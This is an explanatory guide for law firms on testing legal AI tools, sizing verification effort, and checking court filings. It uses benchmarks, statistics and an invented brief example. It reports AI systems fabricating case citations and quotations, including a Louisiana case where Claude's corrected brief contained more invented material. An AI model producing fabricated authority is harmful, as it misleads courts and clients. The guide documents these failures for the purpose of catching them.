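The main change since 2024 seems to be that good systems now do about as well as lawyers on ordinary research questions, while their results on harder work vary widely. Percipient's *New Study* (2026), a press release from a legal services company, reports that nine of ten model variants scored within eight points of one another on document review, but were up to 37 points apart on insurance coverage analysis. Easy benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. The top three on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* scored between 88.3% and 88.6%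 on 1 October 2026. None of these studies repeated the 2024 Stanford questions on newer versions of the same products, so they cannot show how much any one product has improved.

### Why a published score may not apply to a firm's work

Models are trained on far more text about some legal systems than others. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an expert checked the law that models cited in bar exam essays and found errors in 66.9% of references to precedents and 14.8% of references to statutes. A firm that mostly argues from case law should expect a different error rate from one that mostly applies a code. *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates client consultations, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.612 for resolving problems in Chinese law and 0.512 in US law. The Chinese and US questions differed, which may explain part of the gap.

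Published tests have barely covered some jurisdictions. According to *SG-LegalCite* (2026), earlier benchmarks for finding precedents did not cover Singapore, where only domestic precedents are binding. A system could find a relevant English case and still miss the precedent a Singapore court must follow. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that 23 models were better at explaining the law than at directing people to local services, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria.

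Test questions also tend to be tidier than real ones. Vals AI included the jurisdiction in its questions, which a busy associate may forget to do. People without lawyers often describe their problems in terms of popular misconceptions, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may build its answer on a mistaken premise. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), a Thomson Reuters executive argues that a high score reveals little if the tasks don't resemble real legal work, although he was introducing his company's test of its own product.

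A poor answer key can distort a score even more than poor questions can. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI answers to 100 Ukrainian legal questions against two databases of citations. With the smaller database, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be hallucinated. With the larger one, about 1% or less did, and the ranking of the models changed. Most of the citations that had appeared hallucinated were real but missing from the smaller database.

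### A test on the firm's own questions

A firm can avoid many of these problems by testing the system on questions it has already answered. One hundred is a manageable start.

1. Choose the questions at random from closed matters of the kind the system will handle. If lawyers pick them from memory, they will tend to choose neat or interesting ones. Keep the associate's original wording, even where it is vague, and remove anything that identifies the client.

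2. Write down the correct answers before anyone runs the system. The law may have changed since the matter closed, so a lawyer has to check each old answer. She should also list the authorities that a good answer must cite. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a legal claim is reliable only for a particular jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings, so the answer key should record these too.

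3. Hide the answers from the system. If it can search the firm's files, it may find the old memo and copy it. Published judgments from the same matter create a similar problem, which makes questions that never reached a judge especially useful.

4. Add perhaps 20 questions that contain a false premise or have no authority in point, and score them separately from the ordinary ones. For example, ask for the exceptions to a rule that the legislature has repealed. Published results on false premises conflict. Magesh and colleagues found that accuracy was highest on these questions, while Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on those that people had written by hand. The marking may explain some of the difference, because the Stanford graders also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources. A firm should decide in advance whether it will accept that answer.

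5. Run the questions in the way staff will ask them, and record the date, settings and model version. Small differences can matter. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on them rose from 66% to 83%.

6. Grade each wrong answer by kind and severity, and count refusals separately. A system that refuses often can appear safer than it is. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented software packages, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate of five models per package it named, but the lowest per response, because it refused 31.5% of requests.

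7. Repeat the test after each update. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that invented academic references fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between two OpenAI models, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two of Anthropic's Haiku models. A newer version may therefore be worse at the firm's particular task.

### Eight wrong answers in a hundred

Suppose Ms Doyle, the responsible lawyer at the firm, orders this test for a research system. Mr Brandt grades the 100 ordinary questions and finds eight wrong answers. He marks an error as serious if it would have changed the advice or misled a court.

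| Kind of error | Minor | Serious |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | 0 | 1 |
| False quotation | 1 | 0 |
| Mischaracterised authority | 1 | 2 |
| Outdated law | 0 | 1 |
| Omitted authority | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

The measured error rate is 8%, but a different 100 questions from the same files would probably have given a different figure. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far the measured rate could plausibly be from the true rate by chance, is roughly 3.5% to 15%.

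Each end of the interval is the point at which the result would start to look surprising. If the true error rate were 15.2%, a test of 100 questions would produce eight or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time. If it were 3.5%, the test would produce eight or more errors only 2.5% of the time. In mathematical terms, the upper limit is the rate p that solves

Σ (from k = 0 to 8) C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k) = 0.025

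where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 100. The 95% refers to the method. If the firm repeated the test many times with fresh questions, at least 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

If the firm asks the system 1,000 similar questions a year, Ms Doyle should expect between 35 and 150 wrong answers. When planning how many errors her staff may have to catch, she should use a figure near the top of that range. The system has passed if she can tolerate an error rate of 20%, but the test is inconclusive if her limit is 5%, because the true rate could be above or below that.

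The uncertainty is greater for the errors she worries about most. Five serious errors in 100 questions give an interval of about 1.6% to 11%. Even if the test had found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Testing four times as many questions would make the interval about half as wide. With 32 errors in 400 questions, for example, the rate would still be 8%, and the interval would run from about 5.5% to 11%. Whether the system is worth using at that rate also depends on how much time it saves and how much harm each error would do.

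### How a test goes wrong

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for a badly chosen set of questions. Suppose the system is wrong on 2% of easy questions and 22% of hard ones. A test with 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones would give an expected error rate of 8%. If lawyers answer most of the easy questions themselves and 70% of the questions they give the system are hard, the error rate in practice will be 16%, which is outside the interval. Choosing test questions at random from past matters helps only if the system will receive the same mix of work, so the firm should also report separate error rates for easy and hard questions.

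Graders can miss omissions if they read the system's answer before considering the question. If Mr Brandt starts with a fluent memo that cites three cases, he will probably check those three, find them accurate and mark the answer correct. He may never notice a fourth case that defeats the argument. In the example above, he could have missed both omissions and reported an error rate of 6%. He should read the answer key first, and a second lawyer should grade some answers without seeing his marks.

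The answer key can be wrong too, as the government survey was. When the system disagrees with the key, someone should read the sources before marking the answer wrong. But if the firm rechecks only the disagreements, its corrections can only raise the system's score. It should also recheck some answers that matched the key, because the system and the lawyer may have made the same mistake.

A sound test can go out of date without anyone noticing, because a vendor may replace the model behind a product while keeping the same name and interface. Last month's error rate then applies to a system the firm no longer uses. The contract should require notice of such changes. If the vendor won't agree, Mr Pike, who receives the firm's error reports, can run the same 20 questions every week and look for a sudden change in the answers. He should first run them several times in one day, because generated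 answers vary even when the model stays the same. Vals AI submitted each question at least three times for this reason. Sampling the system's live work can also find errors that no test question anticipated.

A system's error count can rise by chance after an update, even if the system has not become worse. Suppose the firm repeats its 100 questions and finds 12 errors instead of eight, because the new version corrected three old errors and made seven new ones. If the update had made no real difference, each of those ten changes would have been equally likely to be a correction or a new error. A split at least as uneven as seven to three would then occur about a third of the time, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the system is worse. Mr Brandt should still read the seven new errors. If five of them miss the same recent amendment, Ms Doyle has good reason to stop using the system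 for questions on that subject until the vendor has fixed it.

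## Deciding how much checking a task needs

Ms Doyle's test gave her a rough idea of how often the research system is wrong. She still has to decide how long Mr Brandt should spend checking each piece of its work. If he researches every question again, the firm gains nothing from the system, but if he only skims the answers, he will miss errors that harm clients.

ABA Formal Opinion 512 leaves much of this decision to the lawyer. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. A specialist legal tool, or one that does a narrow job such as generating ideas, may need less checking, especially if the lawyer's experience with it is a reasonable basis for relying on it. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a few contracts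 may not have to read all the others.

However accurate an AI tool is, a lawyer may not rely on it alone to advise a client, negotiate a claim or do anything else that calls for her personal judgment. If a client asks whether to accept a settlement offer, the lawyer has to form her own view of the offer as well as confirm that the system's citations are accurate.

Few lawyers have the evidence to apply this standard well. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that a lawyer who wants to match her checking to the risk needs to know how often the tool fails at that task, how badly it fails, and how likely a reviewer is to notice. Published studies mostly measure only how often tools fail. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material. Williams points out that the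 policy did not specify how much verification the tool and task required, although a lawyer who ignores a vague policy might also ignore a detailed one.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that proper checking will often use up whatever an AI system saves. Language models can make things up, and users cannot see how they reached an answer, so the only way to tell which statements are reliable is to check them against other sources. Lawyers owe strict duties of honesty to courts and clients, and must therefore verify everything. The net value of AI is what it saves minus the cost of this checking, and Yuvaraj expects the savings and the cost to rise together. In a 2025 commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, he hypothesizes that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and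 the more important checking becomes.

His premises show that someone has to check, but not how long checking takes. The conclusion holds only if checking takes nearly as long as doing the work by hand. Court cases in which lawyers filed invented citations can't be used to measure that time, because those lawyers mostly didn't check.

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, which supports Yuvaraj, describes an AI system doing research that would take a lawyer ten hours and returning 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the argument could take eight hours or more. The time saved depends on how long each case takes to check. At 15 minutes per case, checking takes six and a quarter hours and the lawyer still saves almost four. At 24 minutes per case, she saves nothing. Checking is often quicker than research because she can skip the many useless cases she would have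 had to read to find the useful ones.

One reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), argues that lawyers already verify the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch. It also disputes the comparison with careful work by hand, arguing that many litigators rely on cases they have never read. It criticises Yuvaraj for giving no timings, but gives none itself.

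A lawyer with more than thirty years in practice objected in a comment that an invented case creates a kind of work that ordinary research does not, because a checker can search for a long time before concluding that the case doesn't exist. But the checker can stop early and delete the citation. The greater burden comes afterwards, when someone has to find real authority for the argument or abandon it.

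The same commenter also raised omitted authority, where the paradox is most convincing. Williams says that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That is slightly too strong, since a short independent search will find some missing cases, but a lawyer who needs to be confident that nothing is missing does have to repeat much of the research. By contrast, Law Journal Newsletters (2026) says that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. A single answer for the whole profession would therefore be of little use to Ms Doyle, who needs to know which of her firm's tasks fall into each group.

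### Trials of speed and quality

Researchers have run several controlled trials of AI in legal work, mostly with law students. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave students realistic legal tasks to complete with or without GPT-4, timed each task and graded the results blind. The students were consistently much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

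*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools, Vincent AI, which is a retrieval system, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each completed six tasks, such as writing a client email or analysing a complaint. Each did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations, so differences in students' ability should have had little effect on the comparison.

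Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which covers an earlier draft of the study, reports that Vincent cut completion times by 14% to 37% and o1-preview by 12% to 28%. A 37% cut in time raises output per hour by only 59%, so the largest productivity gains presumably also reflect higher marks. On a five-hour task, cuts of 12% to 37% would save 36 minutes to just under two hours.

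Marks improved on four of the six tasks, by 8% to 15% with Vincent and by roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Both tools mainly made the work clearer, better organised and more professional, and o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three tasks. Neither tool improved the drafting of a non-disclosure agreement, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The researchers found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview. They found three in the work done with Vincent, about as many as in the work done without AI. If every student finished every task, there were 254 pieces of work for each tool, so at most about 4% of the o1-preview work contained a hallucination.

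The completion times should include any checking the students did before they handed in their work. But the students had no client or court to answer to, and they submitted hallucinations that a full citation check would probably have caught. A lawyer who verified every citation in a court filing would therefore save less time than the students did, but the trial did not measure how much less.

A later trial at Minnesota looked more closely at the stages of a task. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes four: summarising the law from a set of materials, answering questions on it, applying it to a client's problem in a memo, and revising that memo. One group had AI for the first and last stages, and the other only for the last. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI improved the students' work at the first stage by 50% to 70%, and that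 they finished faster.

When all the students used AI to revise their memos, weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. A lawyer who asks AI to improve a good draft may therefore have to check whether each change is an improvement, and a count of false citations would not measure the time this takes. The evidence is limited because no comparison group revised without AI. Students whose first memo scored unusually well by luck would tend to score lower on the second anyway. Schwarcz, one of the researchers, also suggested that tiredness and time pressure may have affected the revisions.

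The form of the output also affects how long it takes to check. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on. AI highlighting of the important passages cut the time by 30% without any measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone made no difference. This is probably because students reading highlighted text are already reading the source, whereas students with a summary have to go back to the complaint to confirm it.

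*Default Assistant* helps people review debt claims that the defendant has not answered, and supports its output with highlights and citations. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the tool made reviewers both faster and more accurate. Together with the student trials, this is good evidence against the view that checking normally uses up the time saved, at least where the answer lies in documents the reviewer already has. That view is still plausible for open-ended research that ends in a court filing, because none of these trials held people to the standard a filing requires.

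### Calculating whether a check is worth its cost

A firm can estimate the answer for its own tasks with two formulas. The first is for time:

time saved = time by hand − (time to instruct + time to check)

Suppose a research memo takes five hours by hand. With the system, an associate spends half an hour writing instructions and two hours checking the result. The firm saves 5 − (0.5 + 2) = 2.5 hours, a larger share of the task than either tool saved in the Schwarcz trial. Checking time should include repairs, so if one memo in ten needs three more hours of research because the check found a bad citation, the average saving falls to 2.2 hours. The firm saves nothing once checking takes 4.5 hours, and Yuvaraj is right about tasks like that.

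The second formula shows whether a particular check is worth doing. A check pays when

probability of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss if the error gets through > cost of the check

Suppose the memo has a 3% chance of containing a serious error, a review catches 80% of such errors, and an uncaught error would cost $50,000. The review prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $1,200, so it is worth doing if it costs $600, perhaps for two hours of an associate's time at $300 an hour. If the error would cost only $5,000, the same review prevents an average loss of $120, which is less than it costs. The review breaks even when an uncaught error would cost $25,000.

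A firm rarely knows the probability of an error precisely, but it often doesn't need to. In Ms Doyle's test, the plausible range for serious errors ran from about 1.6% to 11%. With a $50,000 loss, the $600 review is worth its cost at any error rate above 1.5%, which includes the whole range. With a $5,000 loss, it is worth its cost only above 15%, which is higher than any rate in the range. A larger test would not change her decision in either case.

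Ms Doyle needs an average error rate because she is choosing a rule for hundreds of memos. Williams objects that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document because each one is a particular piece of writing. He is right that an average cannot show whether the memo on her desk is wrong, but he also calls for failure rates for each task.

The catch rate is harder to estimate, and it differs between kinds of error. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that confirming a case exists does not reveal whether it has been mischaracterised. It is therefore better to apply the formula to each part of a review separately. In the example, suppose 1% of memos contain a serious fabrication and 2% misdescribe a real case. Looking up every citation costs $100 and catches all the fabrications. Reading the cases costs another $500 and catches 70% of the misdescriptions. Together, the two checks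 still catch 80% of errors for $600.

| Loss if an error gets through | Value of looking up the citations (cost $100) | Value of reading the cases (cost $500) |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $200 | $280 |
| $50,000 | $500 | $700 |

At $20,000, the full review costs $600 and prevents an average loss of $480, so it doesn't seem worthwhile as a whole. Looking up the citations alone costs $100 and prevents $200 of loss, so a firm that treated the review as all or nothing would have missed this cheaper check.

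The formula also shows when to stop reviewing. After the first review of the $50,000 memo, 0.6% of memos still contain a serious error. A second review that caught 80% of these would prevent an average loss of $240 and cost another $600. It would probably prevent even less, because errors that survive one careful reader tend to be hard for the next one to catch. The firm would do better to spend the money on a different kind of check, such as a fresh search for omitted cases.

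### A minimum that the calculation cannot lower

A lawyer must check the citations in a court filing even if the formula shows that the check isn't worth its cost, such as $600 for a $5,000 claim. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to review AI output, including its analysis and citations, before submitting it to a court, and to correct errors such as misstatements of law and missing controlling authority. In New York, a statewide court rule, Part 161, took effect in June 2026. Williams describes it as offering judges a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI to review a filing carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. The rule applies equally to people without lawyers.

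The formula gives the wrong answer here because a firm will normally count only its own loss and its client's. A false citation also wastes the judge's time and the opponent's money, and neither of them agreed to take the risk. Adding those losses to the formula would still leave a problem. Courts rely on a lawyer's signature because they can't check every case themselves, and they could rely on it much less if lawyers checked only when it suited them financially. Some losses also can't sensibly be given a dollar figure, such as when a person faces prison or deportation because of a missed precedent.

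Clients with small claims are also entitled to competent work. Under Model Rule 1.2(c), a client can give informed consent to a limited service if the limit is reasonable. For example, a client might agree that the lawyer will write one letter and not go to court. But the lawyer must still do the agreed work competently, so the client's consent would not allow her to send a letter without caring whether it stated the law correctly.

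The formula therefore helps the lawyer decide how much to check beyond the minimum. If the minimum alone uses up the saving, Williams sets out five choices. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can check, verify everything at full cost, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. He notes that some of these may still expose her to liability. Accepting the risk is not a realistic choice for the citations in a court filing. For the $5,000 claim, using the tool for part of the work is probably best. The tool can put the events in order and draft the statement of facts, while the lawyer supplies three authorities she already knows well. With three citations to check instead of 25, she may meet her duty for much less than $600.

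### Who pays for the checking

Opinion 512 allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for time spent instructing the system and reviewing its output, but not for the hours the system saved. In the five-hour example, at a billing rate of $300, the client pays $750 for two and a half hours instead of $1,500 for five. The client receives the whole saving, and the firm benefits only if it can fill the spare time with other work. An hourly firm therefore has little financial reason to skimp on checking, but it also has less reason to use the system at all.

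Fixed fees have the opposite effect. If the firm charges $1,500 for the memo however long it takes, each hour of checking reduces its profit, so the person deciding how much to check gains by checking less. The opinion also warns that charging the same fixed fee may be unreasonable when AI makes the work much faster. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, finds the opinion's limits on hourly billing understandable but its limits on fixed fees potentially troubling. His article appears on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes much of the opinion but also criticizes its position on fees.

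The critics have a point. A client who agrees to a fixed fee is paying for a result, and a firm that must pass on the whole saving has less money for testing and review. But the opinion stops short of a ban. Under Model Rule 1.5, whether a fee is reasonable depends on several factors besides time, including the difficulty of the work and the result. A firm could reasonably defend a fixed fee by showing how much of it paid for careful checking.

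The firm normally bears some costs itself. A lawyer may not bill a client for learning to use a tool that she will use regularly, although she may be able to if the client asked for that particular tool. Software that is part of the firm's general equipment is overhead, but the firm may pass on a charge for using software on a specific matter if it tells the client in advance. The opinion does not directly address a test like Ms Doyle's, but the test benefits all the firm's clients, so it looks much more like overhead than like work for any one of them.

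### Setting the level of review

Most firms will not do these calculations for every document, but they can do them once for each kind of task and write down the result. How much checking a task deserves depends largely on how much harm an error could do (severity) and whether anyone could undo that harm (reversibility). Ease of checking affects what kind of check makes sense. MIT Sloan reports that AI adoption in general has clustered in areas where people can check the output quickly, such as summarising text.

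A cheap check can be worthwhile even when errors are very rare. Suppose a lawyer spends five minutes, at a cost of $25, recalculating the filing deadline for a $500,000 claim. If she catches 80% of errors, the check covers its cost even if the system gets only one deadline in 16,000 wrong. A harmless list of ideas may not be worth checking even if a third of it is useless, because a lawyer will discard the bad ideas anyway.

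The table is a starting point for a firm's own list. The duties to courts and clients set the minimum in every row.

| Task | Severity of an error | Reversibility | Ease of checking | Level of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing possible arguments for a lawyer | Low | High, since nobody outside the firm sees the list | Easy | Light: the lawyer verifies only the ideas she decides to use |
| Summarising a document for internal use | Low to moderate | High until someone relies on it | Easy if each point links to a page | Light: open the linked page for each point that matters |
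| Routine letter to a client | Moderate | Partial, by sending a correction | Easy | Standard: read it all before it goes out, and compare names, dates and amounts with the file |
| Comparing a contract with the client's preferred terms | Moderate to high | High until the client signs | Moderate | Targeted: read the high-risk clauses in the original and check a selection of the others |
| Research memo that supports advice | High | High until the client acts | Hard, because it may omit authority | Full: read each authority that the advice depends on and search separately for contrary ones |
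| Court filing | High | Low once the court and opponent have it | Moderate for citations, hard for omissions | Full: verify every citation and quotation, and search separately for contrary authority |
| Calculating the last date for a claim | Very high | Usually none after the date passes | Easy | Full: a lawyer works out the date herself each time |

A document can move to a different row when someone uses it for a new purpose. Suppose Ms Hale asks the system to summarise a witness statement for a meeting, and she checks only the points she plans to raise. If she later pastes the summary into a court filing, all of it needs the review a filing requires. She should note on the summary which checks it has had when she first saves it, because a month later neither she nor Mr Brandt is likely to remember.

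## Checking a court filing or legal opinion

A court filing needs full review, and so does a memo or opinion that a client will act on. Mr Brandt therefore has to check every authority in the document before Ms Doyle signs it. Checking only a few and trusting the rest works badly for a single document, though it would save time.

### Why a spot check is not enough

Suppose a brief cites 60 cases, three of them false, and Mr Brandt checks ten at random. He misses all three if they fall among the 50 he leaves alone. The chance of that is

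C(57, 10) / C(60, 10) = (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 117,600 / 205,320 ≈ 0.57

C(60, 10) counts the ways to choose ten citations from 60, and C(57, 10) counts the ways to choose ten that are all genuine. This brief would therefore pass the spot check about 57% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false citation, he would have to check 38 of the 60. If he found one, he would have to check the remaining 22 too.

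Spot checks are more likely to expose a brief with many nonexistent citations than one that someone has already partly cleaned up. The National Law Review (2026) reports that 14 of 60 cited cases in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* did not exist. Ten random checks would have missed all 14 only about 5% of the time.

A spot check also falls short of a lawyer's legal duty. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), where a lawyer had cited a case that ChatGPT invented, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that Rule 11 requires lawyers to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of," the authorities they rely on. The judges added, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that they could think of no other way to ensure that existing law supports an argument. Courts still apply this duty. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) describes *Mercante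 v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 ruling that a lawyer broke Rule 11 by filing cases from an AI tool without confirming them, although the judge imposed no sanction.

### The eight steps

| Step | Error it catches | What software can do | What needs a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every authority | A citation that nobody checks | Extract citations in standard form | Find what it missed, such as a rule stated without a citation |
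| 2. Confirm that each exists in a primary database | Fabricated authority | Look up the name, court, date and number | Decide whether a missing case is invented, mistyped or absent from that database |
| 3. Compare each quotation word for word | False quotation | Mark every difference | Judge whether words left out change the meaning |
| 4. Read enough to confirm that it supports the proposition | Mischaracterised authority | Find the likely passage | Read it in context and decide |
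| 5. Check that it is still good law | Outdated law | List later cases and amendments | Decide whether they affect this point |
| 6. Search for contrary authority | Omitted authority | Run searches and suggest cases | Frame the question, and decide what the court must know |
| 7. Check facts against the record | Wrong dates, names or testimony | Link each statement to a page | Read the page and judge whether the description is fair |
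| 8. Recheck after every edit | Any error the edit introduced | Show what changed | Repeat the earlier steps for the changed text |

A primary database holds the text of judgments and statutes, not articles about them. Reviewers check early on that a cited case exists, because the check is quick and keeps them from wasting time interpreting an invented case.

How much of a case Mr Brandt should read depends on how much the argument relies on it. If the brief cites the case for an undisputed rule, he can read the relevant passage, the facts and the outcome. He should also check whose view the passage gives, because a promising sentence may come from a dissent or from the losing side's argument. If the client's position depends on the case, he should read all of it.

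The search for contrary authority should start from the legal question, because if Mr Brandt searches with the draft's own phrases, he will tend to find cases that agree with it. The duty in *Park* covers only the authorities a lawyer relies on, but Model Rule 3.3 also requires her to disclose to the court any directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction that she knows of and the opponent has not disclosed.

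A written opinion for a client needs the same steps, and arguably more care with contrary cases, because no opponent will read it and point out what is missing. The lawyer should also check the facts against the client's documents and list any she had to assume.

### One paragraph from an invented brief

A roofing contractor is suing a warehouse owner who refuses to pay for extra work. The AI legal system has drafted this paragraph for the contractor. The cases, people and rules are invented, and the citations are shortened.

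> The owner waived the contract's requirement of written notice for extra work. An owner who knows of extra work "cannot later insist on written notice" (*Harrow Paving v. Dunmere*, 2011; see also *Quillon v. Estry Builders*, 2016). Here, the owner's site manager visited the roof four times in March and never objected (Lorne deposition, p. 41).

The software lists the two cases. Mr Brandt adds the deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) and the contract clause, which the draft describes but does not cite. He finds *Harrow* in the database but not *Quillon*, whose volume and page numbers lead to a divorce case. The court's website has no such decision either, so he deletes the citation.

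The quoted words appear in *Harrow*, so a program that searched only for those words would pass them. But the sentence continues "for work he told the contractor to do". The owner in *Harrow* had ordered the extra work, so the case does not support a claim by a contractor whose customer merely knew about it. Mr Brandt marks the proposition as unsupported.

No later decision has overruled *Harrow*. A recent statute requires waivers to be in writing, but only for contracts above $50,000, and this one was for $38,000. He records why the statute doesn't apply so that Ms Doyle doesn't have to work it out again. A new search then turns up *Brask v. Ondell* (2019), in which the state's highest court held that silence alone is not a waiver, so the draft's argument now appears to fail.

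The deposition rescues it. Page 41 records two visits, not four, and on the second the site manager told the crew to finish the extra section. These facts are much closer to *Harrow* than to *Brask*. Mr Brandt rewrites the paragraph:

> The owner waived clause 14's requirement of written notice. Under *Harrow Paving v. Dunmere* (2011), an owner "cannot later insist on written notice for work he told the contractor to do". Silence alone is not a waiver under *Brask v. Ondell* (2019), but here the owner's site manager told the crew to finish the extra section (Lorne deposition, p. 41).

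Ms Hale asks the system to shorten this passage, and in the new version "the owner" told the crew to finish. A comparison of the two versions shows the change. Mr Brandt changes "the owner" back to "the site manager", because the other side will probably argue that a site manager had no authority to order extra work, and the brief must not hide that question.

### The Louisiana order

People easily skip the last step because the document has already passed a check. In the Louisiana case *Brooks v. Lowe's*, the plaintiff's lawyer, Paul Wilkins, used Anthropic's Claude to write a brief. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a law clerk reviewed the draft and found invented quotations. Wilkins gave Claude the list of errors, asked it to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The new version contained more invented material.

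The judge found the errors himself while deciding the motion. His order of 7 April, Edwards (2026), in *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, lists seven false quotations attributed to six real cases, so checking only that the cases existed would not have caught any of them. Some of the errors were small, such as "policy" where the court had written "purpose", but others were not. The brief quoted the phrase "consequential fact" from a case that does not contain it, and the page it cited was about sanctions.

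On 18 May the judge fined Wilkins $1,000. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he also had to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice. Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would make a final check of every citation and quotation in future.

The clerk's review had worked, but the draft changed afterward. A system asked to repair one quotation may also rewrite the sentences around it, so a firm can avoid some rechecking by having a person type in small corrections. If the system makes the correction, the firm should repeat all the steps on the changed text.

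### Citation checkers and second models

Automated citation checkers are most useful for confirming that cases exist and comparing quotations. They depend on their databases, and even the largest can mislead. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented opinions to his 2023 ruling, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text, with links to other invented cases. UNC Law Library reports that they removed the text within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected fabrications. Both have also occasionally linked an invented case to the real one with the same citation. Mr Brandt therefore has to open each link, because a working link doesn't prove that the cited case exists. A checker will also flag a genuine case if its database has a gap.

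Some checkers use a language model to judge whether a case supports the argument, which lets them help with more steps but adds a new source of error. Damien Charlotin, who maintains the best-known database of AI errors in court documents, is testing his own checker, but The Straits Times reports that he can't guarantee it will make no mistakes. A firm could test a checker by planting known errors of each kind in an old brief and counting how many it finds. If it catches every invented case but few mischaracterised ones, Mr Brandt could use it to reduce his searching but would still need to do all of his reading.

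A lawyer might also ask a second language model to check the first one's work. Suppose each model wrongly approves 20% of false citations. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). If they made exactly the same mistakes, both would approve 20%, and the second review would add nothing. Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between, but the lawyer can't tell where just from seeing that the models agree.

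Different models are likely to share some mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text and may search the same database. If a popular article misstates a rule, both may repeat it. The second model also reads the first one's draft, which presents the wrong answer as settled. Repeating the review does not necessarily help, as in *Flycatcher*, where the lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review.

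A second model is more useful for finding faults than for approving work. Mr Brandt can give it the full text of a judgment and ask it to find the sentence that supports the proposition, or the best sentence against it. He can then read whatever it finds in the original. He still has to read the case if the two models agree, though a disagreement gives him a good place to start looking.

### What formal verification can prove

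Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a stated condition for every possible input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose using it for law. In their design, a language model translates a legal rule into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for statutes. Catala attaches exceptions to each general rule, and if two exceptions apply at once, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing between them.

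A small program called the kernel, which contains no language model, then checks the translation. To prove that a deadline never falls before the event that triggers it, the kernel uses a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a formula) to look for any date for which it does. If the solver proves that no such date exists, the condition always holds. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, which the language model can use to try again.

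Heydari and Leowald's simplest example is calculating a deadline under German law. A one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January 2027 ends on 28 February, because February has no 31st. That day is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 1 March. Each step follows a fixed rule, and a verified program would apply those rules correctly every time. This would be valuable because missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims, according to a 2019 Oregon malpractice publication that Heydari and Leowald cite.

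The proof shows that the answer follows from the rule in the program, but not that the program contains the right rule. Heydari and Leowald call this problem the specification gap. If a legislature cut a 30-day limit to 14 days and nobody updated the program, it would still pass the proof above, because a date 30 days after an event is never before it. To narrow the gap, Heydari and Leowald suggest testing the program on worked examples from legal commentaries and displaying the code beside the statute so that a lawyer can compare them. They also cite a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into syntactically valid Catala 88.8% of the time, but valid syntax is weak evidence that the code states the law correctly.

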